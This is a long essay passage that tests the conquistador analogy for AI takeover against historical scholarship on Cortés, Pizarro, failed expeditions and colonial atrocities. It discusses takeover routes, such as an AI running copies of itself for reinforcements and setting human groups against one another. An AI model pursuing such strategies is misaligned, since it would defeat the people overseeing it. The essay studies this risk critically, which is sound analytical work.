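At a population loss of 90 percent the disagreement is enormous, because under the steeper assumption 500 well-armed Spaniards would have faced only ten times their strength, and their victory would surprise nobody. But 90 percent is an estimate of the loss over a century and a half, and Cortés won in two years. The exchange turned to figures of 40 or 50 percent for the first epidemic in central Mexico. At that level, even the steeper assumption leaves the Spaniards facing more than a thousand times their strength.

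The formula is also unfair to Barnett, though, because it counts only how many people died. In the Andes it mattered more who they were. The epidemic of the 1520s may have killed both the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and Pizarro arrived amid the war between two of the emperor's other sons. A disease that killed one Inca in a hundred might have helped Pizarro nearly as much if those two men were among the dead.

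*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, by the historian Robert McCaa, follows Mexico's smallpox epidemic from Cempoala, near the coast, in the months after Narváez landed in April 1520. By the time Cortés returned to the Valley of Mexico in January 1521, Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, was dead. Kokotajlo takes the timing as support, because Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans, entered the capital and taken its emperor hostage before smallpox could help him. But Cortés's one attempt to hold Tenochtitlan without the help of an epidemic ended with the Spaniards fleeing along the causeways, and he took the city only after smallpox had struck. Other things had also changed by then, and smallpox killed his allies too, so the dates don't settle whether he needed the epidemic to win.

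Kokotajlo proposed the Black Death as a further test, predicting that it had not led to small bands of outsiders taking over large parts of Europe. The plague killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans, yet most kingdoms kept the same dynasties. The Ottoman Turks come closest to an exception. They crossed into Europe as allies of one side in a Byzantine civil war and seized Gallipoli in 1354, seven years after plague reached Constantinople, but the civil war helped them more than the plague did.

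For a time Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew this caveat after reading more history. One of the books he reported reading was a 1,400-page narrative by the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott. Prescott is an awkward choice because some recent historians are trying to get away from his way of telling the story, especially the question of how so few Spaniards defeated such large empires. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books by such historians, who consider the question misleading because it leaves out most of the people who did the fighting.

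### Who took Tenochtitlan

The historian Matthew Restall, in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (Oxford University Press, 2021), puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1 percent. Most of the others were Nahuas, who spoke the same language as the Aztecs, and most of those Nahuas had been subjects of the Aztec empire. Some came from the three cities that had jointly ruled it. The ratio of 10,000 to 1 therefore doesn't describe any battle that took place. In 1521 about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 100,000 allies attacked a city that Kokotajlo estimates had 80,000 to 300,000 defenders, so the numbers on the two sides were not very lopsided.

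The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to join Cortés. In *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes them as his most important allies. They contributed tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, knowledge of the country and of how its armies fought, and a safe place to retreat to. Tlaxcala had never belonged to the empire, and its soldiers marched into Tenochtitlan with Cortés in 1519, so he had their help in whatever he achieved before the smallpox. Kokotajlo's summary mistakenly describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling, and has Cortés allying with it only after his flight from the capital.

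Carballo thinks the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards understood their alliance differently. When a Mesoamerican city won a war, it usually took tribute and left the loser's rulers, gods and markets alone. The Tlaxcalans expected a new balance of power of this familiar kind, and they had no way of knowing that Spain was building an empire that would govern people directly.

Camilla Townsend, another historian of the Aztecs, agrees that the Spaniards would have lost without thousands of allies, but argues in *Burying the White Gods* (2003) that technology kept those allies on their side. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés, then asked for peace after he had burned more than ten of their villages, one of which had over three thousand houses by his count. Mounted men could raid a town before anyone could organize its defence. In the campaign of 1521, Cortés recorded no Spanish deaths until after several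 weeks and numerous battles. Townsend considers the ships most important. Seven arrived with men and supplies in the middle of 1520, and three more in early 1521.

The allies' behaviour during the siege fits this. At the end of June 1521 the defenders captured dozens of Spaniards and sacrificed them, and tens of thousands of the allies went home, then returned in July. The usual explanation is that Aztec priests had promised a great victory within eight days, which had passed. On Townsend's and Restall's accounts, the allies were waiting to see who would win. Townsend notices that in Cortés's own account they return just after news of another ship, with gunpowder and crossbows. Restall connects their return to the defenders' retreat into one corner of the island.

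Townsend thinks some Spanish expedition was bound to conquer the Aztecs, whether or not Cortés did. If so, the decisive advantage lay less with his 500 men than with the society that could keep sending more. Kokotajlo writes that the conquests went ahead more or less without support from home, and the Spanish state did barely take part. But private ships kept arriving, which did much to persuade others to back Cortés. Spaniards who were cut off fared much worse. A shipwreck in 1511 left about a dozen of them on the coast of Yucatán, and only two were alive when Cortés arrived eight years later. One had been a slave of the Maya, and the other had married among them and stayed. An AI that could run more copies of itself would have reinforcements, as Cortés did, while one confined to a single set of computers would be more like the castaways.

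The lesson about starting with little information also needs some adjustment. Cortés knew little about Mexico, but this didn't stop him, partly because Moctezuma knew even less about Spain. Moctezuma had watched the coast since 1517, sent painters to record the number of Spaniards, horses and boats, and received reports at all hours as they approached, but his sages could find nothing in their libraries about who the Spaniards were. In Europe, by contrast, the artist Albrecht Dürer was admiring Aztec treasures in the town hall in Brussels in the summer of 1520, a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

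Some of the conquistadors' diplomatic cunning may be invented, since much of the evidence for it comes from the conquistadors themselves. Kokotajlo repeats the traditional story that Cortés seized Moctezuma soon after arriving and ruled the empire through him. Townsend thinks the arrest came months later, in April 1520, when Narváez had landed and Cortés had nothing left to lose. Cortés had a legal motive for giving an earlier date. The Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war, and if Moctezuma had already submitted, the Aztecs who rose against the Spaniards were rebels.

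The Spaniards' allies weaken the argument if it is meant to show that 500 men can beat an empire. Kokotajlo's own version is closer to what the historians describe, since he attributes much of the Spaniards' success to diplomacy and imagines AIs setting humans against humans. The alliance explains the Aztecs' defeat, but it leaves the harder question of why the Spaniards, rather than the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. Restall writes that in August 1521 Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco were poised to become the strongest powers in the region, and the thousand or so Spaniards were very far from controlling it. Wars in and around the former empire went on for another 26 years.

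During those years, Spaniards kept arriving by ship while epidemics kept killing Indigenous people. The Tlaxcalans kept fighting beside the Spaniards, some as far away as Central America, and obtained some self-government, which lasted through the sixteenth century. Miller takes such rewards as a sign that an AI might keep its promises to human allies to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo says that the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Both are partly right, since Tlaxcala had privileges that its neighbours lacked, but held them under a Spanish king whose rule it could no longer have overthrown.

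In a comment on his essay, Kokotajlo wondered whether it was disease that allowed the Spaniards to dominate their allies after 1521. If so, Barnett is closer to right about the making of New Spain than about the fall of Tenochtitlan. For people tempted to use an AI against their rivals, whether they could still get rid of it after winning would then be a more important question than whether it could defeat everyone at once.

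### Where Europeans failed

Many Spanish expeditions in the Americas failed. Kokotajlo, anticipating the charge that he had picked convenient cases, writes that the conquistadors did not have many failures to set against a few successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was only one Indian Ocean to conquer. But Juan Ponce de León tried to settle Florida in 1521 and died of an arrow wound. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten, landed there in 1528 and marched about 300 men inland, and only four survivors of his expedition reached Mexico, eight years later. Francisco de Montejo, a veteran of Cortés's expedition, failed twice to conquer Yucatán before his son took part of it in the 1540s. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

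Hernando de Soto's failure is the hardest case to explain if experience made the difference. He was at Cajamarca and saw how Pizarro captured the Inca emperor. In 1539 he took about 600 men into what is now the southeastern United States and seized one chief after another. He won most of his battles, but no single chief could surrender the whole country. After four years, de Soto and half of his men were dead, and the survivors had fled to Mexico.

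The Mapuche of southern Chile held the Spaniards off for much longer. The anthropologist Jacob Sauer describes their resistance in Americas Quarterly's *When Chile's Indigenous Made the Spanish Back Down*. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor, and soon only one Spanish settlement was left in their territory. One of their leaders, Lautaro, had been a captive of the Spaniards and knew their horses and habits. At the end of the century the Mapuche killed another governor and drove the Spaniards north of the Bío Bío River. In 1641 a Spanish marquis travelled to Quilín, in Mapuche territory, and agreed with the chiefs that the river would be the frontier. Sauer considers this a recognition of Mapuche independence. Other scholars think the Spaniards still regarded the Mapuche as vassals, but Spain didn't rule them. The Chilean army finally occupied the territory between 1861 and 1883.

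The Comanche went further and became the stronger party. They acquired horses from Spanish New Mexico around 1700. *The Comanche Empire* (2008), by the historian Pekka Hämäläinen, describes how they came to dominate the southern plains, trading with some Spanish settlements while raiding others. Smallpox killed a great many of them in 1780 and 1781, but they remained a leading power in the region for decades. That counts against Barnett's view of what epidemics do to a society, at least for people who lived in mobile bands and didn't depend on one ruler. Like the Comanche, the Mapuche had no emperor or capital to seize.

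Outside the Americas, disease often worked against Europeans. According to *The Partitioning of Africa* (Bolt 2016), between 250 and 500 of every 1,000 Europeans who travelled to tropical Africa before the mid-nineteenth century died, mostly of malaria. In the early 1570s Francisco Barreto led several hundred Portuguese soldiers up the Zambezi towards the gold mines of Mutapa, in what is now Zimbabwe, and fever killed most of them, including Barreto. Europeans moved into the African interior in force only once they had quinine, along with steamships and much better guns. Kokotajlo argued that this is no evidence against his view, because if fever kept Europeans out, their technology and experience were never properly tested.

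That seems right, but it applies to the Americas as well, where disease helped the Europeans. North Africa and maritime Asia were fairer tests, because neither side had such a large advantage in immunity there. In *Myths of military revolution* (2018), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, even more, by deferring to powerful non-European states. The Asian Review of Books' review of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, notes that Portugal and the Habsburgs committed huge amounts of men and money to North Africa and got very little for it. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese one at Alcácer Quibir, and the Portuguese king died in the battle.

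In Asia, trading rights mostly depended on the goodwill of local rulers, according to Times Higher Education's review of *Empires of the Weak*. A Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Canton in 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell. England's East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine. Even Albuquerque was less successful than Kokotajlo suggests. He took part in a disastrous attack on Calicut in 1510 and failed to take Aden in 1513, so he never closed the Red Sea route to rival traders.

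| Region | Whom disease favoured | What small European forces achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru | Europeans | Toppled two empires within a few years; full control took decades |
| Florida and the Southeast | Europeans | Several failed expeditions in the early sixteenth century |
| Southern Chile | Europeans | Lost most of their footholds; the Mapuche stayed independent until the 1880s |
| Southern Great Plains | Europeans | Settlements on the edge of Comanche country |
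| Tropical Africa | Africans | Mostly coastal forts until the late nineteenth century |
| North Africa | Neither | A few coastal towns and some costly defeats |
| Indian Ocean before 1750 | Neither, roughly | Ports, and control of some sea routes |

Europeans conquered large empires quickly where disease helped them and they could capture a ruler with many resentful subjects. Disease alone wasn't enough, as the Mapuche and Comanche cases show, and it wasn't always necessary. A few hundred Spaniards took Manila in 1571 without much help from epidemics, though they faced many small communities rather than an empire. Sharman may also understate the importance of technology, because Portuguese warships were better than anything else in the Indian Ocean. That would explain why Albuquerque's conquests were ports.

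Bengal is the best case for Kokotajlo's argument outside the Americas. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive beat an army of perhaps 50,000 with about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, after secretly arranging for one of the enemy's commanders to hold back his troops. A small force exploited a divided opponent without the help of an epidemic. But the battle came two and a half centuries after the Portuguese reached India, and the East India Company needed almost another hundred years to subdue the rest of the subcontinent.

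### Three successes out of how many?

Kokotajlo says he knew about Cortés and Pizarro, wanted a third example, guessed that the same period would contain a similar story, and found Albuquerque on the morning he started writing. He treats this as a successful prediction, but he was looking for a success, and a period with enough expeditions will contain a few successes even if most fail.

A hypothetical example shows how much the method of choosing cases matters. Suppose there were 40 expeditions, and we want to know whether such expeditions succeed half the time or one time in ten. If we draw three at random and all three succeeded, that result is 125 times as likely at the higher rate, so it is strong evidence for that rate. If we instead search all 40 for three successes, we are almost certain to find them at the higher rate, but we also have a 78 percent chance of finding them at the lower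 one. Finding them therefore favours the higher rate by less than 1.3 to 1, which is hardly any evidence.

Kokotajlo's better answer is that three such conquests within about 30 years, by men from the same part of Europe, can't be a coincidence. They probably have a common cause. But Spain and Portugal were also sending out far more expeditions than anyone else, which would produce several successes close together even if only a small share of expeditions succeeded. The three conquests also weren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés, and Kokotajlo's own explanation depends on his having done so.

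None of this refutes the claim that a small force can take over. Mexico is a counterexample to the view that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés had allies, but not when he landed. An estimate of how often such attempts succeed, however, has to include the failures. Narváez had the same kind of weapons and training as Cortés and, in 1520, twice as many soldiers. He lost that army to Cortés in one night, and in 1528 he disappeared after drifting out to sea on a makeshift raft off the Gulf coast.

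## The case that the harm was known and chosen

Historians who reject the word "unintended" base their case on the many records that officials of Spain and the United States left of how they governed. They argue that people in authority heard early and often, usually from their own side, that their policies were killing Indigenous people, and kept those policies because they wanted the gold or the land. Few of these historians think that Columbus or Andrew Jackson set out to kill everyone.

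### Gold on Hispaniola

Early governors of Hispaniola took tribute and labour from the Taíno informally. History Skills' *How the encomienda system worked in the New World* explains that Nicolás de Ovando, who arrived in 1502 with about 2,500 settlers, turned this practice into a formal system. According to Macmillan's textbook account, a colonist with an encomienda commonly received a chief and the chief's whole kin group, and owed them food, shelter and instruction in Christianity in return for their work. The encomienda did not give him ownership of land or people.

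In practice he sent gangs of men to dig and wash gravel in the Cibao, the gold country in the interior, while other people planted cassava to feed them. Some workers came from far away. In 1514 officials assigned the 44 people of Catalina de Habacoa, a chief from the southwest of what is now Haiti, to two Spaniards in Higüey, at the eastern end of the island (Revue Indigène, *Catalina de Habacoa*, 2025). An account of the mines reproduced by Far Outliers (2025) puts the island's output in its best decade at around two thousand pounds of gold a year. One mine owner filled the saltshakers at his parties with gold dust. The same account puts the workforce at three or four thousand people a day, perhaps as many as ten thousand.

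Columbus had written that Hispaniola's people were its real wealth, because they grew the food and dug the gold. Yet colonists worked them to death. An encomendero held his workers at the governor's pleasure, and the next governor might give them to somebody else, so the encomendero had good reason to get as much gold out of them as he could while he had them. He could also buy replacements for those who died, because from about 1509 slave raiders were emptying the Bahamas to supply the island. In an account from about 1515, which the National Humanities Center's *The Enslaved Indians of the Spanish Caribbean* reprints, the Spaniards who ran the mines notice that their workers' numbers "dwindled every day". Smallpox reached the island only at the end of 1518, when most of the Taíno were already dead.

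### The sermon and the Laws of Burgos

In December 1511 the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told a congregation of colonists in Santo Domingo that their workers were falling ill and dying of overwork. He then corrected himself, saying "you kill them with your desire to extract and acquire gold every day". The encyclopedia entry *Burgos, Laws of* quotes the sermon and treats the 1512 laws as the crown's answer to such complaints.

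According to RallyPoint's *The Burgos Laws of 1512*, King Ferdinand first ordered the friar Montesinos back to Spain for punishment. After Montesinos put his case to him in person, Ferdinand had scholars meet at Burgos, where they held more than twenty sessions. The laws they produced kept pregnant women and children under 14 from heavy work and gave miners forty days' rest after five months of digging. They also forbade colonists to use people as pack animals and forbade anyone to call an Indian "dog".

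The Laws of Burgos left the encomienda in place, and their preamble, which Tarpeia's *The Laws of Burgos* gives in English, is mostly about the failure to make the Taíno Christians. The remedy was to move the Taíno to new villages beside the Spaniards, where priests and overseers could reach them more easily. The inspectors who were supposed to enforce the rules were established colonists who received Indian workers as part of their pay. According to Bartolomé de las Casas, Bishop Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, who presided at Burgos, had several hundred Taíno working for him on Hispaniola.

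Las Casas came to Hispaniola as a colonist with Ovando, became a priest, and held an encomienda in Cuba until 1514, when he concluded that it was unjust and gave it up. He spent the next fifty years telling the Spanish court what its subjects were doing. The death tolls he reported are often far too high, and for a time he recommended importing enslaved Africans to spare the Indians, which he later bitterly regretted. But his career is good evidence that a Spaniard of the time could see what was wrong with the encomienda.

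### The New Laws and the colonists' revolt

The crown had doubts about slavery from the beginning. Ferdinand and Isabella stopped a sale of Indigenous captives in Spain in the 1490s, and in 1537 Pope Paul III declared that the peoples of the Americas were free by nature. In 1542, after hearing Las Casas, the emperor Charles V issued the New Laws. Mexico News Daily's *Book reveals the lesser-known story of Mexico's Indigenous slaves* quotes their central provision: "no Indian can be made into a slave under any circumstance". The laws also took encomiendas away from officials and clergy and required every other encomienda to revert to the crown when its holder died, which would have ended the system within a generation.

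The colonists had expected to leave their encomiendas to their children. In Mexico, the official Charles sent to enforce the laws saw the opposition and suspended the most contentious ones. In Peru, the new viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing them, and Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the conqueror, raised an army against him. Charles dropped the ban on inheritance in October 1545, but the news had not reached Peru by January 1546, when Pizarro's men killed the viceroy in battle near Quito. Two years later a royal envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, defeated Pizarro and had him beheaded. Gasca won partly by promising that colonists could keep their encomiendas, and afterwards he gave the rebels' encomiendas to colonists who had switched to the king's side.

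In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and jurists at Valladolid considered whether the conquests were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, argued that Spain could make war on the Indians before converting them, because they were natural inferiors in Aristotle's sense, worshipped idols and sacrificed innocent people. Las Casas replied for five days, reading from a manuscript. He held that the Indians were fully rational, that war was a worse evil than the sacrifices it might prevent, and that only peaceful preaching could make real converts. The judges met again in 1551 and never published a verdict. The town council of Mexico City was pleased with Sepúlveda and voted to send him a gift. Conquests resumed, and in 1573 the crown told its subjects to call them "pacifications".

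Spain's debate at Valladolid undermines the claim that the harm was unintended, because everyone there knew that conquest killed people, and they disagreed about what could justify it. Few, if any, other empires have argued so publicly about whether they had the right to exist.

### Slavery under other names

The ban on enslaving Indigenous people stayed in force after 1545, at least on paper. In *The other slavery* (2016), Andrés Reséndez, a historian at the University of California, Davis, estimates that between 2.5 and 5 million Indigenous people were slaves at some time between 1492 and 1900. Most of them were women and children, whereas the roughly 12.5 million Africans carried across the Atlantic on slave ships were mostly adult men.

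In an interview for the Harvard Center for International Development's *The Other Slavery*, Reséndez explained how colonists got round the law. Even before 1542 it had let them buy people whom other Indians had enslaved, and enslave cannibals, so Spaniards reported cannibals all over the Caribbean. Afterwards they relied on arrangements that were not officially slavery:

- An encomienda was supposed to bring its holder a share of what people produced, but people who had nothing to give except their labour ended up in something close to slavery.
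- Under the repartimiento, a labour draft, communities sent workers to mines and public works for a few weeks or months. The law required wages, which often came as food and clothes, and mine owners kept people longer than it allowed.
- Courts sentenced members of peoples whom Spain called enemies, such as the Apache, to ten or twenty years of service, and colonists could buy the service.
- In debt peonage an employer advanced money to a worker, who could not leave until he had repaid it. Food and clothing added to the debt, which sometimes passed to his children.

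Reséndez counts labour arrangements as slavery when they combined forcible removal, no freedom to leave, violence or the threat of it, and little or no pay. This definition is broad enough to include convicts, orphans and unpaid wage labourers, according to the review *What's in a Name?*. His estimate of how many people were enslaved is also rough, because an illegal trade leaves no port records. In Indian Country Today's interview about *The Other Slavery*, he called his range "very preliminary" and guessed that it would rise.

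Spanish kings tried to enforce the ban. Reports of continuing slavery reached Philip IV, and in the 1670s and 1680s the crown ordered officials across the empire to free the slaves. Reséndez told the Harvard Center for International Development that the governor of Chile refused, replying in effect that the king meant well but did not understand that freed slaves there would turn on the colonists and destroy the colony. Elsewhere, colonists kept their slaves by registering them with the government as "Indians in deposit".

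Reséndez concludes of slavery that "simply making it illegal solves very little" without enforcers as determined as the slavers. The law did some good where there were such enforcers. In about 1549 Alonso López de Cerrato, who presided over the high court for Central America, freed the Indian slaves of Guatemala, and the colonists hated him for it. Oversight was generally better near Mexico City and Lima, where crown officials lived, and worst on the frontiers and in the mining districts.

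### Removal after the deaths had begun

In the United States, the government itself removed Native people from their land. According to historian Jeffrey Ostler's *Trails of Tears, Plural* (Humanities, 2024), it moved about 88,000 people from the eastern United States across the Mississippi in the 1830s and 1840s, and between 12,000 and 17,000 of them died during the round-ups, in detention or on the way. Of the 19,000 Cherokee whom the army began rounding up in May 1838, about 2,000 died in the camps that summer, before the journey began.

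More died after they arrived. The Sauk and Mesquakie, two allied peoples from in and around Illinois, numbered about 6,500 in 1830. Officials moved them to eastern Iowa, then western Iowa, then Kansas, each time because settlers wanted the land they were on or because nobody had decided where to put them. By 1860 hunger and disease had reduced them to 1,280, and after the Civil War the government moved them again, to Oklahoma.

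President Andrew Jackson said he was saving Indigenous peoples from extinction by giving them a home away from white settlers. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who watched a party of Choctaw cross the Mississippi in December 1831, saw it differently. HistoryNet's *Surviving Genocide* quotes his conclusion that Americans destroyed the Indians "legally, philanthropically, without shedding blood". He was wrong about the bloodshed. In August 1832, American troops and a gunboat killed about 260 Sauk and Mesquakie, many of them women and children, as they tried to cross the Mississippi at Bad Axe, in Wisconsin.

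Ostler's argument about intent, set out most briefly in *Was Indian Removal Genocidal?* (2020), depends on timing. Jackson might have believed what he said in 1830. But the removals went on for two decades, and officials knew after the first few that people were dying in large numbers. The Cherokee National Council had told the American public that it saw "nothing but ruin before us". A government that cared about the victims would have stopped, or at least considered stopping, and this one did neither. Ostler accepts that continuing a policy with genocidal consequences is not quite the same as designing one to kill, but he thinks the distinction is too technical to excuse Jackson.

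Jackson aimed at removal and was ready to use an army to achieve it, but the deaths in the camps gained him nothing. They were harm through disregard, on an enormous scale. The distinction between intended harm and harm through disregard matters more for the comparison with AI than for judging Jackson.

The House passed the Indian Removal Act by only 102 votes to 97, so three changed votes would have defeated it. One could still object that Jackson had little choice, since settlers would have taken the land whatever Congress did. Ostler also doubts that defeating the act would have saved the Cherokee homeland, because Georgia would have kept pushing and most opponents of the act disliked Georgia's methods but expected the Cherokee to go west eventually.

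### Why wanting land is worse than wanting labour

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (2006), the Australian anthropologist and historian Patrick Wolfe argued that settlers who come to stay need the land itself, and that the people already living on it are in the way simply by being there. A settler society therefore tries to dissolve the existing societies and build its own in their place. It can do this by killing people, expelling them, breaking up their shared land into private plots, or absorbing them until nobody is left who can claim the land as a member of a nation. Wolfe called this a logic of elimination, and thought that it could become genocide but was not the same thing.

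American racial rules are one of his best examples. Whites held both Black people and Indians in contempt, but they wanted labour from Black people and land from Indians, and they classified each group accordingly. Under the "one-drop" rule, a single Black ancestor made a person Black, which increased the number of people slave owners could own. Each white ancestor, however, made a person less Indian, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

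Wolfe's theory also explains why becoming farmers with a written constitution did not protect the Cherokee. A settled, prosperous nation was harder to dislodge, so Georgia had more reason to hurry. The theory works less well where newcomers needed the inhabitants, as French fur traders did, and it explains little about Hispaniola, where the colonists badly wanted Taíno labour and most of the Taíno died anyway. Being useful to a stronger party gives some protection, but not much if that party is in a hurry and expects to find replacements.

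### California

The killing was most open in California. The historian Benjamin Madley studied it almost week by week for *An American Genocide* (2016) and summarized the evidence in an interview with Karlin, *The Hidden History of How California Was Built on Genocide*. Between 1846 and 1873, non-Indians killed at least 9,492 to 16,094 California Indians in more than 370 massacres and hundreds of smaller attacks. Indians killed fewer than 1,500 non-Indians. By Madley's lowest figures, state militiamen killed 1,342 people and US soldiers killed 1,688, so vigilantes did about two-thirds of the killing. The legislature raised up to $1.51 million for militia expeditions, and by 1863 the federal government had given the state more than $1 million to help cover their cost.

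The Indian population fell from about 150,000 to 30,000 over the same years. The killings Madley counted account for 8 to 13 percent of that fall, so most of it must have had other causes, mainly disease, hunger and fewer births. Officials contributed to those too. According to the USC Shoah Foundation's report of a Madley lecture, *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, workers at the Round Valley reservation got 480 to 910 calories a day, and later 160 to 390, although the reservations had hundreds of cattle.

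California law made the harm easier to inflict. From 1850 Indians could not vote, sit on juries or testify in court. In 1851 the governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect a "war of extermination" until the Indians were extinct. He presented this as a prediction, though it concerned the conduct of people he was supposed to govern.

How to interpret a letter from a later governor depends on what he already knew. In 1859 John Weller authorized a militia under Walter Jarboe to fight the Yuki of Round Valley, and wrote that it must spare women and children. Guenter Lewy, a political scientist who rejects the charge of genocide against the United States, cites the letter in *Were American Indians the Victims of Genocide?* (History News Network) as a caution that had little effect. In *Denial of Genocide in the California Gold Rush Era* (2021), Ostler adds what Weller knew. Jarboe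 had told him that "nothing short of extermination" would rid the country of the Yuki, and an army captain had reported in August that settlers around Round Valley were waging a war of extermination. After Jarboe claimed to have killed 283 warriors in a few months, Weller disbanded the company and thanked him for how he had conducted the campaign.

Gary Clayton Anderson, a historian of Indian removal, thinks that Californians murdered only about 2,000 Indians, and that disease had already cut the population to 35,000 by 1851. Ostler checked the sources and found that Anderson had repeatedly treated a count of part of a region as a count of the whole. In one case, Anderson took the roughly 4,000 people whose leaders signed a single treaty to be the entire population of several river valleys, which included the villages of people who had refused to sign. California's superintendent of Indian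 affairs estimated the state's Indian population at 75,000 to 100,000 in 1852. Anderson gives no source for his figure of 2,000 murders, so Madley's much better documented figures are preferable.

### The dispute over the word genocide

The Polish jurist Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" during the Second World War, and the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) gave it a narrower legal meaning. The convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, seriously harming them, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group, preventing births within it, and transferring its children to another group. Any one of these acts is genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such".

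Lewy reads the words "as such" in the Genocide Convention's definition as a requirement about motive, so that the perpetrator must want to end the group because of what it is. On that reading, settlers who wiped out a people to get its valley might not have committed genocide. International courts have interpreted the definition more broadly. In 2001 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a person who kills for money or power can still have genocidal intent if he aims to destroy the group.

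Agreement that there was genocide is widest for California. Madley finds evidence there of all five acts in the Convention's definition. The historian Michael Magliari thinks that definition is too loose and would limit the word to campaigns of extermination, but he still applies it to some communities in the north of the state. Even Lewy grants that some of the massacres might show genocidal intent, because the killers openly said that they wanted to destroy the Indians. Governor Gavin Newsom called it genocide when he apologized on the state's behalf in 2019. The Nation's *Naming America's Own Genocide* points out that Californians at the time, both supporters and opponents, called it "extermination". Alan Taylor, a historian of early America, objects that a word coined for the Nazis' organized slaughter distorts an age of much weaker governments. But a weak government that pays volunteers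 to kill people can still intend to destroy them.

Fewer historians call Indian removal genocide. Ostler does, while Anderson and others call it ethnic cleansing, and Claudio Saunt prefers "expulsion". *Yes, Native Americans Were the Victims of Genocide* (History News Network, 2015), by the historian Roxanne Dunbar-Ortiz, applies the term genocide to American policy as a whole. David Stannard's *American Holocaust* (1992) applies it to the whole hemisphere over four centuries, and counts people who died of introduced diseases among the victims.

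The claim that the harm was known and chosen is most disputed for deaths from disease. Lewy attributes 75 to 90 percent of Indian deaths to diseases that Europeans brought unintentionally, and says that nobody can intend what medical science would discover only centuries later. Ostler answers that people in California knew that those they had driven from their food would starve and sicken, so a plan to take the land was also a plan to starve and sicken them. His answer is convincing for the 1850s, but nobody in 1520 could have predicted what smallpox would do.

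Some of Lewy's other claims are weaker. He writes that no regular army unit committed an atrocity like the one at Sand Creek, in Colorado, where volunteers killed between 70 and 250 Cheyenne and Arapaho in 1864. But regular troops attacked about 400 Pomo at Clear Lake, in California, in 1850, and their commander reported killing at least 60 and probably more than 100. Lewy also calls the whole conflict a tragedy between farmers and nomadic hunters who would not settle down, but the Cherokee were settled farmers.

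In a review of *Surviving Genocide*, Conrad notes that Native communities today widely accept as fact that their ancestors suffered genocide, while historians worry about overgeneralizing. *There Is No Question of American Indian Genocide* argues that countries with Indigenous populations helped shape the legal definition so that Indigenous claims would fail. The drafters did drop a proposed article on destroying a group's culture, and several settler countries were among those opposing it. Under the Genocide Convention, though, a finding of genocide depends on what particular people intended towards a particular group. "The Americas" covers thousands of officials and hundreds of peoples, so a finding about Jarboe and the Yuki does not transfer to the Jesuits among the Wendat.

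### Blankets and vaccine

In June 1763, during a war between Britain and an alliance of Indigenous nations, two Delaware leaders came to Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, to persuade the garrison to leave. The British refused and gave them two blankets and a handkerchief from the smallpox hospital. "I hope it will have the desired effect," the trader William Trent wrote in his journal. The traders later billed the army for the blankets, stating what they had been used for, and the army approved the bill. A few weeks after the meeting, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, proposed the same method to a subordinate, apparently without knowing it had been tried. He wrote of wanting to "extirpate this execrable race".

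Nobody knows whether the attempt to spread smallpox with blankets at Fort Pitt in 1763 worked. Smallpox was already in the area, and blankets spread it much less well than sick people do. This is the only well-documented case of its kind. The evidence doesn't support the story that the US Army gave infected blankets to the Mandan, on the upper Missouri, in 1837, because the journal its supporters cite attributes the outbreak to steamboat passengers. Paul Kelton calls the search for more such episodes "a quest of futility", and Kracht (2015) agrees in a review of Kelton's book on smallpox among the Cherokee, *Cherokee Medicine, Colonial Germs*. Fort Pitt therefore does very little to explain why so many people died. But it does show that by 1763 Europeans understood contagion well enough to try to use it, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for exposing people to disease after that.

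The English physician Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people from smallpox. In 1803 the Spanish crown sent the physician Francisco Javier de Balmis to take the vaccine to its colonies. The vaccine would not keep for the whole voyage, so he took about twenty orphan boys and infected them two at a time, passing the cowpox from arm to arm during the crossing. His expedition and the local boards it set up vaccinated hundreds of thousands of people, many of them Indigenous.

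President Thomas Jefferson began vaccinating Indians in 1801, though some of them suspected a trick and many officials took little interest. In 1832 Congress voted $12,000 for a larger campaign, and President Andrew Jackson signed it into law while removing the same peoples from their homes. The government vaccinated tens of thousands of people over the following years, and the programme saved lives. But Jackson's secretary of war, Lewis Cass, decided against sending surgeons as far up the Missouri as the Mandan. When a steamboat brought smallpox there in 1837, the disease killed all but one or two hundred of the Mandan.

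### Disregard as the better reading

Defenders of the comparison with AI can accept nearly all of this history, because Hawking's dam builder and Yudkowsky's superintelligence both know the harm they are doing. These writers meant harm through disregard, which "unintended" describes poorly. Indian removal is a much better example of such harm than smallpox, because Jackson wanted the land and the deaths that followed didn't change his mind.

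This seems right, and it strengthens the argument about AI in one respect. In 1511 Montesinos told the colonists what they were doing, and they asked for his removal. Since the harm didn't come from ignorance, the case weakens the hope that an AI system which understood people well would treat them well.

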